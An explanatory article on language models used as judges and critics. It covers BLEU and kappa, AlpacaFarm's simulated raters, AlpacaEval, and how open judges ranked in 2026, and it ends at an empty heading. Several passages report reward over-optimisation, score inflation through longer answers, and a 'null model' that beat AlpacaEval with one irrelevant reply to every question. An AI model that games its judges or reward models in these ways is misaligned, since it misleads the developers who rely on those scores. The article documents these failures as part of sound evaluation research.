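# Language models as judges and critics of other models' answers: AlpacaFarm, FairEval and Shepherd

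## What model judges and critics do

Much of what people ask language models has no single right answer. For example, there are many good ways to explain a leap year or turn down an invitation. Developers still need to know which of two models answers better and which training examples are worth keeping. They used to ask people to judge, but since 2023 they have increasingly asked another language model. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) calls this the dominant way of evaluating language models.

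A *judge* is a language model that scores an answer or picks one of two answers as better. A *critic* is a language model that writes a *critique*, which explains what is wrong with an answer and how to improve it. One model can do both jobs if given different instructions.

### Word overlap and human raters

The older automatic method compares an answer with a reference answer that somebody wrote in advance, and counts the words they share. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, is the best-known version. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, from single words up to runs of four:

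BLEU = BP × exp(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + w₃ log p₃ + w₄ log p₄)

Here pₙ is the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and wₙ is the weight on n-grams of length n, normally the same for every n. The brevity penalty, BP, is 1 if the answer is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the answer's length and r is the reference's. An answer that shares no four-word sequence with the reference scores 0, unless the software smooths the counts.

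Take the question "Why do we have leap years?" and suppose the reference reads "The Earth needs about 365¼ days to circle the Sun, so we add a day every four years." Here are two answers:

- **Answer A:** "A calendar year of 365 days is nearly six hours too short, and a 29 February every fourth year makes up the difference."
- **Answer B:** "The Earth is spinning more slowly, so we add a day every four years."

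A is right and B is wrong. But A scores 0 because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference, while B scores well because it repeats eight of the reference's words in a row.

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) found a rank correlation of 0.34 between BLEU and human ratings on Twitter exchanges. On technical chats about the Ubuntu operating system, the correlation was 0.12, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Ratings from two groups of people correlated at about 0.95.

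BLEU can work on open-ended answers if a strong model has already answered the question well. The difficulty is then getting that answer. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested BLEU on about 900 pairs of chatbot answers that users had voted on. With five references per question, all written by strong language models, BLEU picked the users' favourite 74.2% of the time, a few points behind a large model trained for the purpose. Always picking the longer answer got 65.1%. BLEU fell to 60.9% with a single reference from a very small model, and it did poorly on maths and reasoning.

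Human raters need no reference answer, but they must be paid for every comparison. For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers a median of $21 an hour. Collecting preferences on 10,000 questions cost $3,000, and evaluating one more model on the 805 test questions cost another $242. Their simulated raters cost $12 per 1,000 comparisons, against $300 for people. Careful rating is also slow. For *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), three researchers labelled 80 pairs of answers and took about three minutes on each pair. A crowdworker's preference cost about 30 cents, but written criticism costs far more. *Shepherd* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports a vendor's quote of $8 per example.

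### Three formats

Model evaluators work in three basic formats. With the leap-year question, their outputs might look like this:

| Format | What the model reads | What it returns | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | The question and both answers | "A" | Ranking models; preference data for training |
| Direct scoring | The question and one answer | "9" for A; in a separate run, "2" for B | Filtering data; scoring many models cheaply |
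| Written critique | The question and one answer (here B) | "The cause is wrong. The Earth's spin slows far too little to need an extra day. Say instead that an orbit takes about 365¼ days." | Revising the answer; helping a human rater |

Pairwise comparison is the simplest task for a judge, which only has to say which answer is better. But Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Evaluators usually avoid this by comparing every model with one fixed reference model. Developers can also use preferences to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a number, and then train another model to write answers that get high numbers. Unlike a pairwise judge, a reward model scores each answer by itself, a distinction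 also made in *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges.

Direct scoring needs only one run per answer, and a developer can discard training examples that score below a threshold. But on a scale of 1 to 10, two answers of slightly different quality often get the same score. Zheng and colleagues also expected scores to shift more than preferences when the judge model changes. They compared the two formats by turning the scores of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, into preferences. On first-turn questions where both formats produced a winner, it was the same one 97% of the time. With ties counted, the formats agreed 70% of the time.

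Either format can include a reference solution, which helps when the judge might get the question wrong itself. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to ten maths questions, with the answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 3 of 20 when they had GPT-4 solve each problem separately first and then put its solution in the prompt.

The value of a critique depends on what a person or model does with it, such as deciding how far to trust an answer or rewriting it. Critiques are harder to check than verdicts because they don't rank answers, so there are no human votes to compare them with. A critic can also correctly judge an answer to be bad but give the wrong reason.

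The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes further variants, such as ranking a list of answers or selecting the best few. It also lists uses outside evaluation, including choosing which retrieved documents to show a model and which reasoning step to pursue.

### Win rate, agreement rate and kappa

*Win rate* is the share of questions on which the judge prefers the answer of the model under test to that of a fixed reference model. Interpreting a win rate of 55% requires knowing the reference model, the questions and the judge.

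*Agreement rate* describes the judge. It is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the human verdict. The trouble with it is luck. McHugh, in an article on rater statistics, traces the worry to the statistician Jacob Cohen, who pointed out in the 1960s that raters who merely guess will still agree some of the time. *Cohen's kappa* takes that share out:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and can be negative.

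AlpacaFarm's simulated raters agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time when choosing between two answers, with no ties allowed. If both sides pick the first answer half the time, they agree by chance on the first answer in 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of cases and on the second in another 0.25, so pₑ = 0.50. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30. Agreement among people was also low. A crowdworker outside the majority vote agreed with it only 66% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.32 by the same calculation.

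If ties are allowed and the three labels (first, second, tie) are equally common, guessing produces agreement only a third of the time, so 65% agreement gives a kappa of (0.65 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.48. Percentages from three-way and two-way choices therefore aren't directly comparable. Wang, Li and colleagues, whose human labels were win, tie or lose, report 52.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.24 for GPT-4 with a standard prompt. The agreement is far below AlpacaFarm's 65%, but the kappa is closer to AlpacaFarm's, which is roughly 0.30. Even the kappas are only loosely comparable, because the questions and raters were different.

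Dropping ties raises measured agreement, because the items people call ties tend to be the hard ones. Zheng and colleagues report both versions for GPT-4. With ties counted, GPT-4 and human experts agreed on 66% of first-turn votes, and the experts agreed with each other on 63%. Without ties, the figures were 85% and 81%. People usually quote the higher pair, which rests on 859 of the 1,343 votes.

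Something similar probably explains a result in Norman and colleagues. They tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, the question set from Zheng and colleagues' paper, and found raw agreement 34 to 41 percentage points above kappa for all of them. The judge with the best kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. On a balanced two-way choice, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. Their percentage leaves out the items that people called ties, while the MT-Bench labels include ties, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Norman and colleagues attribute the size of the gap to balanced labels, which is hard to follow because balanced labels keep chance agreement low. Their broader advice to report kappa along with the percentage still seems right.

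Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label dominates. If two raters each choose A 95% of the time, they would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an actual agreement of 92% gives a kappa of only 0.16. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are lopsided by design, and reports raw agreement with two alternative corrections. Kappa also has no universal pass mark. Across ten studies of model judges in medicine, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) finds kappas from 0.59 to 0.88, well above the figures for general chat, but the tasks and raters differ, so the medical judges were not necessarily better.

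### From critiques of summaries to MT-Bench

Model critics appeared slightly before today's model judges. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to find flaws in summaries, because they worried that people would soon be unable to check model outputs unaided. In one example, a model summarises a story's setting as a medieval kingdom. After a critique that the setting is a video game, the revised summary places the kingdom in Minecraft. Human labellers who could see model critiques found about 50% more flaws than those working without them. Saunders and colleagues also trained the models to judge whether an answer had any flaw at all, because on the critique task the model had to produce a criticism even of a perfect answer.

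Scoring by GPT-4 became popular with Vicuna, a chatbot that university researchers built by retraining Meta's LLaMA model. The Vicuna Team (2023) put 80 questions to several chatbots and had GPT-4 grade the answers two at a time. The team told GPT-4 to score each answer from 1 to 10 based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and to give both scores before explaining them. This format combines scoring with pairwise comparison, since the judge gives scores but sees both answers. The team advertised "90%* ChatGPT quality", with a note at the asterisk calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The figure was based on total scores, which were 638 for Vicuna and 693 for ChatGPT, or 92%. In the same verdicts, GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as good as ChatGPT's or better on only 45% of the questions.

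In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues, several of them from the Vicuna team, published the first systematic check of model judges. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with a follow-up each, collected answers from six models, and gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Their term "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) came into common use. They also named most of the faults that later researchers have studied, including judges' tendencies to favor answers in a certain position, longer answers and their own answers.

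### How AlpacaFarm, FairEval and Shepherd fit together

AlpacaFarm, FairEval and Shepherd all date from 2023 and cover different parts of this practice. In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues asked whether prompted models can replace human raters, both for testing models and for training them. Their judges were OpenAI models (GPT-4, ChatGPT and the older Davinci003), which outsiders can pay to query but cannot download. The simplest judge in the later *JudgeBench*, which names its preferred answer without explanation, is adapted from AlpacaFarm's.

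FairEval is the code and data that Wang, Li and colleagues released with *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*. They used the Vicuna prompt and the 80 Vicuna questions to test whether GPT-4 and ChatGPT change their verdicts when the two answers swap places.

A team at Meta built Shepherd, a critic model, by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B, or training it further, on critiques from online forums and paid annotators. LLaMA-7B is an open model, meaning people can download its weights and retrain it. It has 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which is small by the field's standards.

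The three papers are linked partly by shared test questions. Shepherd's test set has 352 items, of which 50 come from AlpacaFarm and 50 from FairEval. These two samples could overlap, because AlpacaFarm's 805 questions include the 80 Vicuna questions that make up FairEval. GPT-4 and human raters both graded the critiques in the Shepherd study, by scoring them from 1 to 7 and by comparing them in pairs. Any fault in GPT-4 as a judge can therefore distort Shepherd's results as a critic.

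## AlpacaFarm: replacing human raters with prompted models

By 2023 OpenAI and other companies had improved their chat models with human preferences, but they published little about how, and the work was expensive for outsiders to repeat. Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm so that researchers could test training methods on simulated preferences and pay people only after finding a method worth the money. The simulator would succeed if it ranked the methods in the same order as an experiment done entirely with people. Whether simulated preferences could also train a good chat model was a separate question, and the results there were less encouraging.

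### Training data and methods

The instructions come from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions with example answers. Dubois and colleagues kept 10,000 for future use and split the rest four ways:

| Part | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10,000 | Teaching LLaMA-7B to follow instructions by example |
| Preferences | 10,000 | Pairs of answers for raters to compare |
| Unlabelled | 20,000 | Fresh instructions for methods that need them |
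| Validation | 2,000 | Development and tuning |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the first part turned LLaMA-7B into a model called SFT 10k. SFT 10k then wrote two answers to each instruction in the second part, and a human or simulated rater picked the better one. Every method started from SFT 10k and these 10,000 choices.

One method, Binary FeedME, just trains SFT 10k further on the preferred answers. The more successful ones mostly begin by fitting a reward model. The fitting adjusts each answer's score, R, until this formula predicts the raters' choices as well as possible:

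P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises that to 73%.

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a question and the program returns the one with the highest score. Expert iteration trains the model on answers selected in this way, so that it needs to write only one. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a form of reinforcement learning. It repeatedly adjusts the model to increase the average of

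R(answer) − β × log(p(answer) / p₀(answer))

where p is the probability that the current model gives to the answer, and p₀ is the probability under SFT 10k. The second term penalises the model for drifting away from its starting point, and β sets the size of the penalty.

### The 13 simulated raters

Dubois and colleagues first tried a single GPT-4 prompt. It agreed with people well enough, but its verdicts hardly varied, whereas people disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves. They therefore built a pool of 13 simulated raters and drew from it at random. Five ran on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003. The prompts differed in their worked examples, the number of pairs they contained and the reply format. One GPT-4 rater was instructed to prefer long answers and another to prefer short ones. All 13 ran at temperature 1, so the same prompt could produce different verdicts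 on different runs. Changing the underlying model altered the verdicts more than changing the prompt did.

ChatGPT was the hardest to use because it often declined to choose, replying that neither answer was better. Dubois and colleagues found they could remedy this either by lowering the probability of words such as "Neither" and "Both" or by asking for a short explanation followed by a true-or-false field for whether the first answer was better. With GPT-4 the problem was cost, so they put up to five pairs of answers into one request to spread the cost of the worked examples across them.

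The simulated raters also tended to prefer whichever answer came first, so Dubois and colleagues randomised the order for every comparison. This stops the tendency from helping one model more than another, though it doesn't remove it.

For training only, AlpacaFarm reversed a quarter of the verdicts at random to imitate people's inconsistency. It did this by replacing half of the verdicts with coin tosses, since half of the tosses would match the original verdict. It therefore paid for only half the verdicts, which brought the cost to $6 per 1,000 comparisons.

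### The test questions

The test set has 805 questions. Dubois and colleagues wanted it to resemble what people had typed into a public demo of the Alpaca model, but they could not publish those messages for privacy reasons. Instead, they combined questions from five public sets: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna. Typical questions are about the causes of the Great Depression or toys that encourage imaginative play. As a check, they computed simulated win rates for 11 systems on 200 real demo messages, and these were closely correlated with the win rates on the public questions (r² = 0.97).

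A model's score is its win rate against Davinci003, which was about as good as the models that Dubois and colleagues were training.

### Agreement on single comparisons

To choose human raters, Dubois and colleagues tested 34 crowdworkers on 25 comparisons on which most of the student authors agreed. They kept the 16 who matched the authors more than 70% of the time. They later dropped one whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. This was questionable because the study was meant to test whether models like GPT-4 match people, although losing one worker in sixteen probably changed little.

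The pool of prompted models agreed with the human majority 65% of the time, close to the 66% for a held-out human rater. The best single GPT-4 prompt reached 68%.

The 65% figure is hard to interpret because the human majority is itself unreliable. If all pairs were equally contentious and each person picked the more popular answer with a probability of 0.74, a held-out person would agree with a majority of three others 66% of the time, as observed. A judge that always picked the more popular answer would agree with that majority 83% of the time. But if people agreed completely on a third of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, no judge could do better than about 66%. The truth is presumably in between, so the simulated raters may have had a good deal of room for improvement.

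Dubois and colleagues found further evidence for this when they compared the majority vote of four simulated verdicts with that of four human ones, which should remove some of the noise on both sides. The two majorities still disagreed on 38% of pairs when the simulated verdicts came from the pool, and on 33% when they came from one of the best GPT-4 prompts.

### Agreement on rankings

AlpacaFarm ran its main experiment twice, once with simulated raters and once with people. Each time, the raters supplied the training preferences and judged the final models. For models that weren't trained on these preferences, such as GPT-4, only the judging differed.

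| Model | Simulated win rate | Human win rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% | +9.2 |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% | +8.5 |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% | −8.3 |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% | −5.7 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% | −3.8 |
| SFT 52k (all the Alpaca data) | 39.2% | 40.7% | −1.5 |
| SFT 10k | 36.7% | 44.3% | −7.6 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% | −1.3 |
| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% | −8.1 |
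| LLaMA-7B, no fine-tuning | 11.3% | 6.5% | +4.8 |

Each win rate has a standard error of between one and two percentage points.

Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation (Spearman's) of 0.98. The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The rankings of these ten models differ by two swaps of neighbours. People preferred PPO to ChatGPT and SFT 10k to SFT 52k, and the simulated raters had both pairs the other way round. Each swap adds 2 to Σd², so ρ = 1 − 24/990, or 0.98.

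That correlation is partly due to easy cases, since any reasonable judge would put GPT-4 first and untuned LLaMA-7B last. Among the six models that Dubois and colleagues trained themselves, the correlation is 0.94, and the two rankings differ only in the order of two neighboring models. A random ordering would match this well only 6 times in 720, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but six models are a small sample.

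Neither mismatch is very worrying. The two SFT models are close in quality. PPO, a 7-billion-parameter model, probably beat ChatGPT because Dubois and colleagues had told ChatGPT to keep its answers short, and both kinds of rater preferred longer ones. Without that instruction, and with a slightly different simulated rater, ChatGPT's win rate was 89% and PPO's was 44%.

The simulated win rates are less trustworthy than the order. Simulated raters gave GPT-4 a win rate about nine points higher than people did, and Davinci001 one eight points lower. Noise could explain some of this, because people's verdicts are less consistent than the simulated pool's, and inconsistency pulls every win rate towards 50%. That would lower GPT-4's win rate and raise Davinci001's. But noise can't explain why people gave untuned LLaMA-7B a lower win rate than the simulated raters did. Another possible cause is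 that nine of the 13 simulated raters ran on GPT-4 or ChatGPT, and Dubois and colleagues found that simulated raters favour answers from their own model. These results can't separate the two explanations.

The gaps matter most when the win rate is near 50%. PPO lost to Davinci003 in the simulated experiment and beat it in the human one, so a researcher using only the simulator would have wrongly concluded that PPO couldn't beat Davinci003. Training settings didn't transfer well either. The best β was 0.02 with human preferences and 0.002 with simulated ones.

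### Why rankings can match when single verdicts don't

Rankings average over hundreds of questions, and errors that don't favour any model mostly cancel out. Suppose a judge gets a share e of its verdicts wrong, at random. A model with a true win rate of w will then have a measured win rate of

e + (1 − 2e) × w

If e is 0.35, true win rates of 70% and 40% become 56% and 47%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 9, but the better model stays ahead, and 805 questions are easily enough to detect the difference. True win rates of 50% and 45% would become 50% and 48.5%, a gap too small to detect with that many questions. Dubois and colleagues left the random reversals out of the final tests because reversing a quarter of the verdicts would have halved every gap without changing the expected order.

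The argument fails if the errors favour some models over others. Data from *AlpacaEval*, a benchmark that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) developed from AlpacaFarm, give a clear example. They compared several judges with the same crowdworkers' preferences:

| Judge | Agreement on single pairs | Rank correlation over nine models |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval's GPT-4 prompt | 69.2% | 0.97 |
| One person | 65.7% | 1.00 |
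| The Vicuna team's GPT-4 prompt | 65.3% | 0.98 |
| Always pick the longer answer | 62.2% | 0.27 |
| ChatGPT | 57.3% | 0.72 |

Always picking the longer answer agrees with people almost as often as GPT-4 with the Vicuna prompt does, but it produces a nearly useless ranking because its mistakes always favor models that write longer answers. ChatGPT has the lowest agreement of the five and still ranks models far better than the length rule. Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that nine models are too few for precise correlations, but the contrast is large enough to show that agreement on single pairs is a poor guide to how well a judge will rank models. Anyone who wants to use a judge to rank models should therefore test its rankings directly, although this is expensive because it takes many human verdicts (about 18,000 for the win rates of 22 models).

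### Reward over-optimisation

A reward model only estimates what raters like. At first, the answers usually improve as training raises their scores. Beyond some point, training increasingly produces answers that the reward model overrates, so the scores keep rising while raters like the answers less. A developer who watches only the scores won't notice this problem, which is called *reward over-optimisation*.

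Dubois and colleagues tested for overoptimization by running PPO for more steps and by raising n in best-of-n and expert iteration. They repeated the test with human raters, with the simulated pool, and with a single GPT-4 prompt at temperature 0, which makes its verdicts almost deterministic. In each case the same kind of rater supplied the training preferences and judged the results. With both human raters and the simulated pool, win rates rose and then fell, and PPO typically peaked after 40 to 80 steps of a 390-step run. With the single GPT-4 prompt, win rates never fell. A researcher using that prompt would have concluded that much longer training was safe and that best-of-1024 was far better than PPO, although people preferred PPO.

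Dubois and colleagues argue that this happened because a reward model can easily learn to imitate a consistent judge, which leaves few errors for the training method to exploit. The design of the test probably contributed too, because the same GPT-4 prompt was used to judge the final answers. Any feature that GPT-4 rates more highly than people do would have counted as an improvement.

AlpacaFarm measures the consistency of each source of verdicts by its variance, which is how often a single verdict conflicts with the majority of three others from the same source. Variance was 0.10 for the GPT-4 prompt, 0.26 for the pool of prompted models, 0.35 for human raters and 0.43 for the pool with a quarter of its verdicts reversed.

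AlpacaFarm tested which kind of inconsistency mattered by training reward models on verdicts from the pool and from the single GPT-4 prompt, with and without random reversals, and using them for best-of-n. Without reversals, win rates kept rising as n grew, even with the pool's 13 raters. Adding reversals produced most of the over-optimisation, and the effect was strongest when reversals were combined with the pool.

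Dubois and colleagues tried reversing 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of verdicts, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that caused over-optimisation. The resemblance to the human curves is therefore partly a product of that choice, which weakens the claim that AlpacaFarm reproduces human behaviour. Random reversals are also a crude model of human inconsistency, because they affect obvious cases as often as close ones. The experiment shows that random reversals are enough to cause over-optimisation, but people's preferences might also cause it for other reasons.

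### Training a model for people to use

The noise that made the simulator more realistic also made it less useful for training models. Dubois and colleagues asked people to compare the outputs of several trained models with those of Davinci003. PPO trained on human preferences won 55% of the time. PPO trained on preferences from the single GPT-4 prompt won 50%, about the same as best-of-16 with a reward model based on human preferences (51%). PPO trained on preferences from the noisy pool won 43%, no better than SFT 10k, the model it started from, which won 44%.

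Simulated raters and people disagreed sharply about the benefit of training on the noisy pool. Simulated raters preferred the PPO model trained on it to Davinci003 46.8% of the time, compared with 36.7% for SFT 10k, a gain of ten points. People saw no gain. A rise in a simulated win rate is therefore weak evidence that users will like a model more, particularly when the model learned from the same simulated raters.

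A researcher studying how training methods will behave with human raters needs a judge with human-like noise, but a developer who wants labels for training should use the most accurate and consistent judge available. The developer can still expect a somewhat worse model than human labels would give. The size of the five-point gap between GPT-4 and human labels is uncertain, since the gap is about twice its standard error.

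### Limits of the experiment

AlpacaFarm's questions are mostly simple and have no follow-ups, so the results may not carry over to long conversations or specialist work. Every model Dubois and colleagues trained started from LLaMA-7B. The human judgments came from only 16 or 13 crowdworkers (the paper gives both numbers), who, like the simulated raters, preferred long answers and lists.

Neither the human nor the simulated raters were good at catching false statements. When asked who made Berlin, SFT 10k replied that the German people did. After PPO training on simulated preferences, the model wrote a long history in which the Romans conquered the city and renamed it "Berlinium". After PPO training on human preferences, it gave a more plausible account in which Bismarck was the mayor. Dubois and colleagues say it is unclear whether any of the training improved the models' knowledge or accuracy.

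The judges were also much stronger than most of the models they judged. GPT-4 can plausibly tell which of two answers from a 7-billion-parameter model is better. A company training the world's strongest model has no stronger judge to use, and AlpacaFarm provides no evidence about that case.

### AlpacaEval and its standing in 2026

The same group released AlpacaEval in 2023. It kept the 805 questions, the randomised order and the comparison with Davinci003, but replaced the pool of raters with one GPT-4 prompt at temperature 0. Variation between raters doesn't help when the aim is only to score a model. AlpacaEval also raised the limit on answer length from 300 tokens (word fragments) to 2,000. Scores on the two tests are therefore not comparable.

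Davinci003 soon became too easy to beat. GPT-4 won 95.3% of its comparisons and ChatGPT won 86.1%, which left little room to rank better models. AlpacaEval 2.0 made GPT-4 Turbo both the judge and the reference model. The judge returns a single token, and the program uses that token's probability to record the strength of the preference instead of counting a win or loss. According to *AlpacaEval*'s documentation, a run costs less than $10 and takes under three minutes.

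Competition among developers on the leaderboard exposed weaknesses in the test that had mattered less when researchers used it privately. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that models could raise their scores by writing more, and introduced a statistical correction for length. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant reply to every question. Its length-corrected win rate is 86.5%, compared with 78.5% for the best genuine entry.

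AlpacaEval also took from AlpacaFarm the design of comparing every model with one fixed reference model, and the choice of reference affects the ranking. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested 22 reference models on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark with 750 questions. For each judge, they compared the ranking based on a single reference with the ranking from all possible pairs, using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau was 0.96 for a middling reference model, Gemma 3 27B, and 0.82 for the strongest one, o3. On about 500 of the 750 questions, o3 beat every other model, so those questions gave no information about which of the other models was better. Very weak reference models had the opposite problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues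 found the same pattern on AlpacaEval's questions.

By this standard, Davinci003 was a good choice for AlpacaFarm because it was close in quality to the models under test. GPT-4 Turbo was a poor choice for ranking the weaker models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the original Alpaca model beat it only 2.6% of the time.

Using a fixed reference also means that it takes more questions to separate closely matched models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that confirming a 55-to-45 advantage between two models takes 617 questions on which the two get different verdicts against the reference. In their data, the verdicts differed on 45% to 61% of questions, depending on the reference, so the full test would need between about 1,000 and 1,400 questions. If AlpacaEval is similar, its 805 questions are too few. Models that differ widely in quality need far fewer. On the original AlpacaEval, 150 questions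 were enough to separate 74 of 78 such pairs.

The AlpacaEval leaderboard is now mainly of historical interest. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's guide, its last official update was on 27 December 2024, so it includes none of the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The maintainers added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025, but its verdicts aren't comparable with the published scores. Researchers still use the stored results as data. For example, *CollabEval* (2026) uses 204 older submissions to help estimate the scores of the 17 newest from fewer verdicts.

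Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the original measurements in full. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page shows that the company shut down Davinci003 in January 2024 and the AlpacaFarm paper's version of ChatGPT that September. In 2026 it retired the paper's version of GPT-4 and the version of GPT-4 Turbo used in AlpacaEval 2.0. The old verdicts remain available, but the same judges can't score new models. If the judge were an open model, anyone who had kept a copy of the weights could still run it.

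## Choosing an open model as judge

An open model also lets a developer judge private data without sending it to another company. Some open judges now come close to the best closed ones, though poor quality has been the usual objection to them. Others do little better than guessing on hard questions, and a judge that does well on one test can do badly on another.

Recent studies provide a starting list of open judges. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), a study of how judges use rating scales, used four: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B, Qwen3.5 122B and GPT-oss 120B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

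### Three test sets for judges

MT-Bench measures agreement with human preference, while JudgeBench measures whether a judge can recognise a correct answer. JudgeBench converts difficult datasets in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding into pairs of answers labelled only by correctness. When it came out in 2024, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing. RewardBench, originally a test for reward models, consists of pairs with one chosen and one rejected answer.

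RewardBench's standard loading program always puts the better answer first, so a judge that always picks the first answer gets a perfect score. Kappa is then 0 for every judge, however good, because the correct label never varies. Norman and colleagues avoided this by shuffling the order of the answers.

### How the open models of early 2026 compare

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges from nine providers on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons, 350 JudgeBench pairs and 2,981 RewardBench pairs. With repeats and swapped orders, they collected about 541,000 judgments. The table gives kappa for the eight open models and the two best closed ones, with each model's rank among the 21 in brackets.

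| Judge | Released | JudgeBench | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | Feb 2026 | 0.875 (1) | 0.489 (2) | 0.879 (4) | $5.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | Feb 2026 | 0.841 (2) | 0.511 (1) | 0.898 (1) | $2.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 0.720 (4) | 0.461 (6) | 0.873 (7) | $0.60 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Mar 2026 | 0.715 (5) | 0.430 (17) | 0.834 (10) | $1.00 |
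| GPT-oss 120B | Aug 2025 | 0.687 (6) | 0.441 (12) | 0.880 (3) | $0.15 |
| GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | 0.596 (11) | 0.442 (11) | 0.838 (9) | $1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Dec 2025 | 0.545 (13) | 0.486 (3) | 0.826 (12) | $0.56 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Apr 2025 | 0.289 (19) | 0.406 (18) | 0.616 (21) | $0.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2024 | 0.283 (20) | 0.465 (5) | 0.769 (17) | $0.90 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Apr 2024 | 0.271 (21) | 0.392 (20) | 0.679 (19) | $1.20 |

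Llama 3.3 70B is fifth on MT-Bench and second from last on JudgeBench. A developer who had looked only at MT-Bench would have picked a judge that often fails to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The MT-Bench ranks mean little, though, because all 21 kappas lie between 0.376 and 0.511. With 2,391 items, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.015, so the 0.035 gap between fifth and seventeenth place is not much more than noise. JudgeBench scores range much more widely, from 0.271 to 0.875, but its 350 pairs are too few to separate Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and GPT-oss 120B.

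Human disagreement probably explains much of why the judges' scores are so close on MT-Bench. When Zheng and colleagues counted ties, their experts agreed with each other on 63% of first-turn votes and 67% of second-turn votes. If the three labels are equally common, those rates correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.5, the same range as the judges'. A better judge has little room to score higher when the experts it is compared with disagree this often.

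The JudgeBench figures may also understate how well some open models judge. Norman and colleagues switched off or shortened step-by-step reasoning for most models that have it, but they list no such setting for GPT-oss 120B or MiniMax M2.7. A developer who lets Kimi K2.5 or DeepSeek V3.2 reason before answering might get better verdicts than the table shows, though each verdict would cost more.

### Does raw agreement overstate skill?

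On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement. Chance agreement alone can't explain this gap. They put chance agreement at about a third, and at that rate 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, not the roughly 0.48 they report.

The reported percentages leave out ties, which probably explains the rest of the gap. If chance agreement is one third, Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa of 0.51 corresponds to 67% agreement with ties counted, compared with the reported 84.9%. GPT-4's agreement falls by almost the same 18 points in Zheng and colleagues' results. So roughly half of the 34-point gap between Gemini's reported agreement and its kappa comes from leaving out ties, and the other half comes from chance agreement.

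The agreement and kappa reported on JudgeBench are similarly mismatched. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 96.4% agreement would give a kappa of 0.93 on a balanced two-way choice, but the reported kappa is 0.84. JudgeBench's labels include no ties, so perhaps the percentage omits pairs where the judge output a tie or no usable verdict.

A developer should therefore first decide whether ties matter. If the judge must always pick a winner, the relevant figures are the two-way agreement rate and a kappa computed on the same pairs. If "equally good" is a useful verdict, the developer should also test the judge on ties and expect much lower agreement.

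### Newer open models

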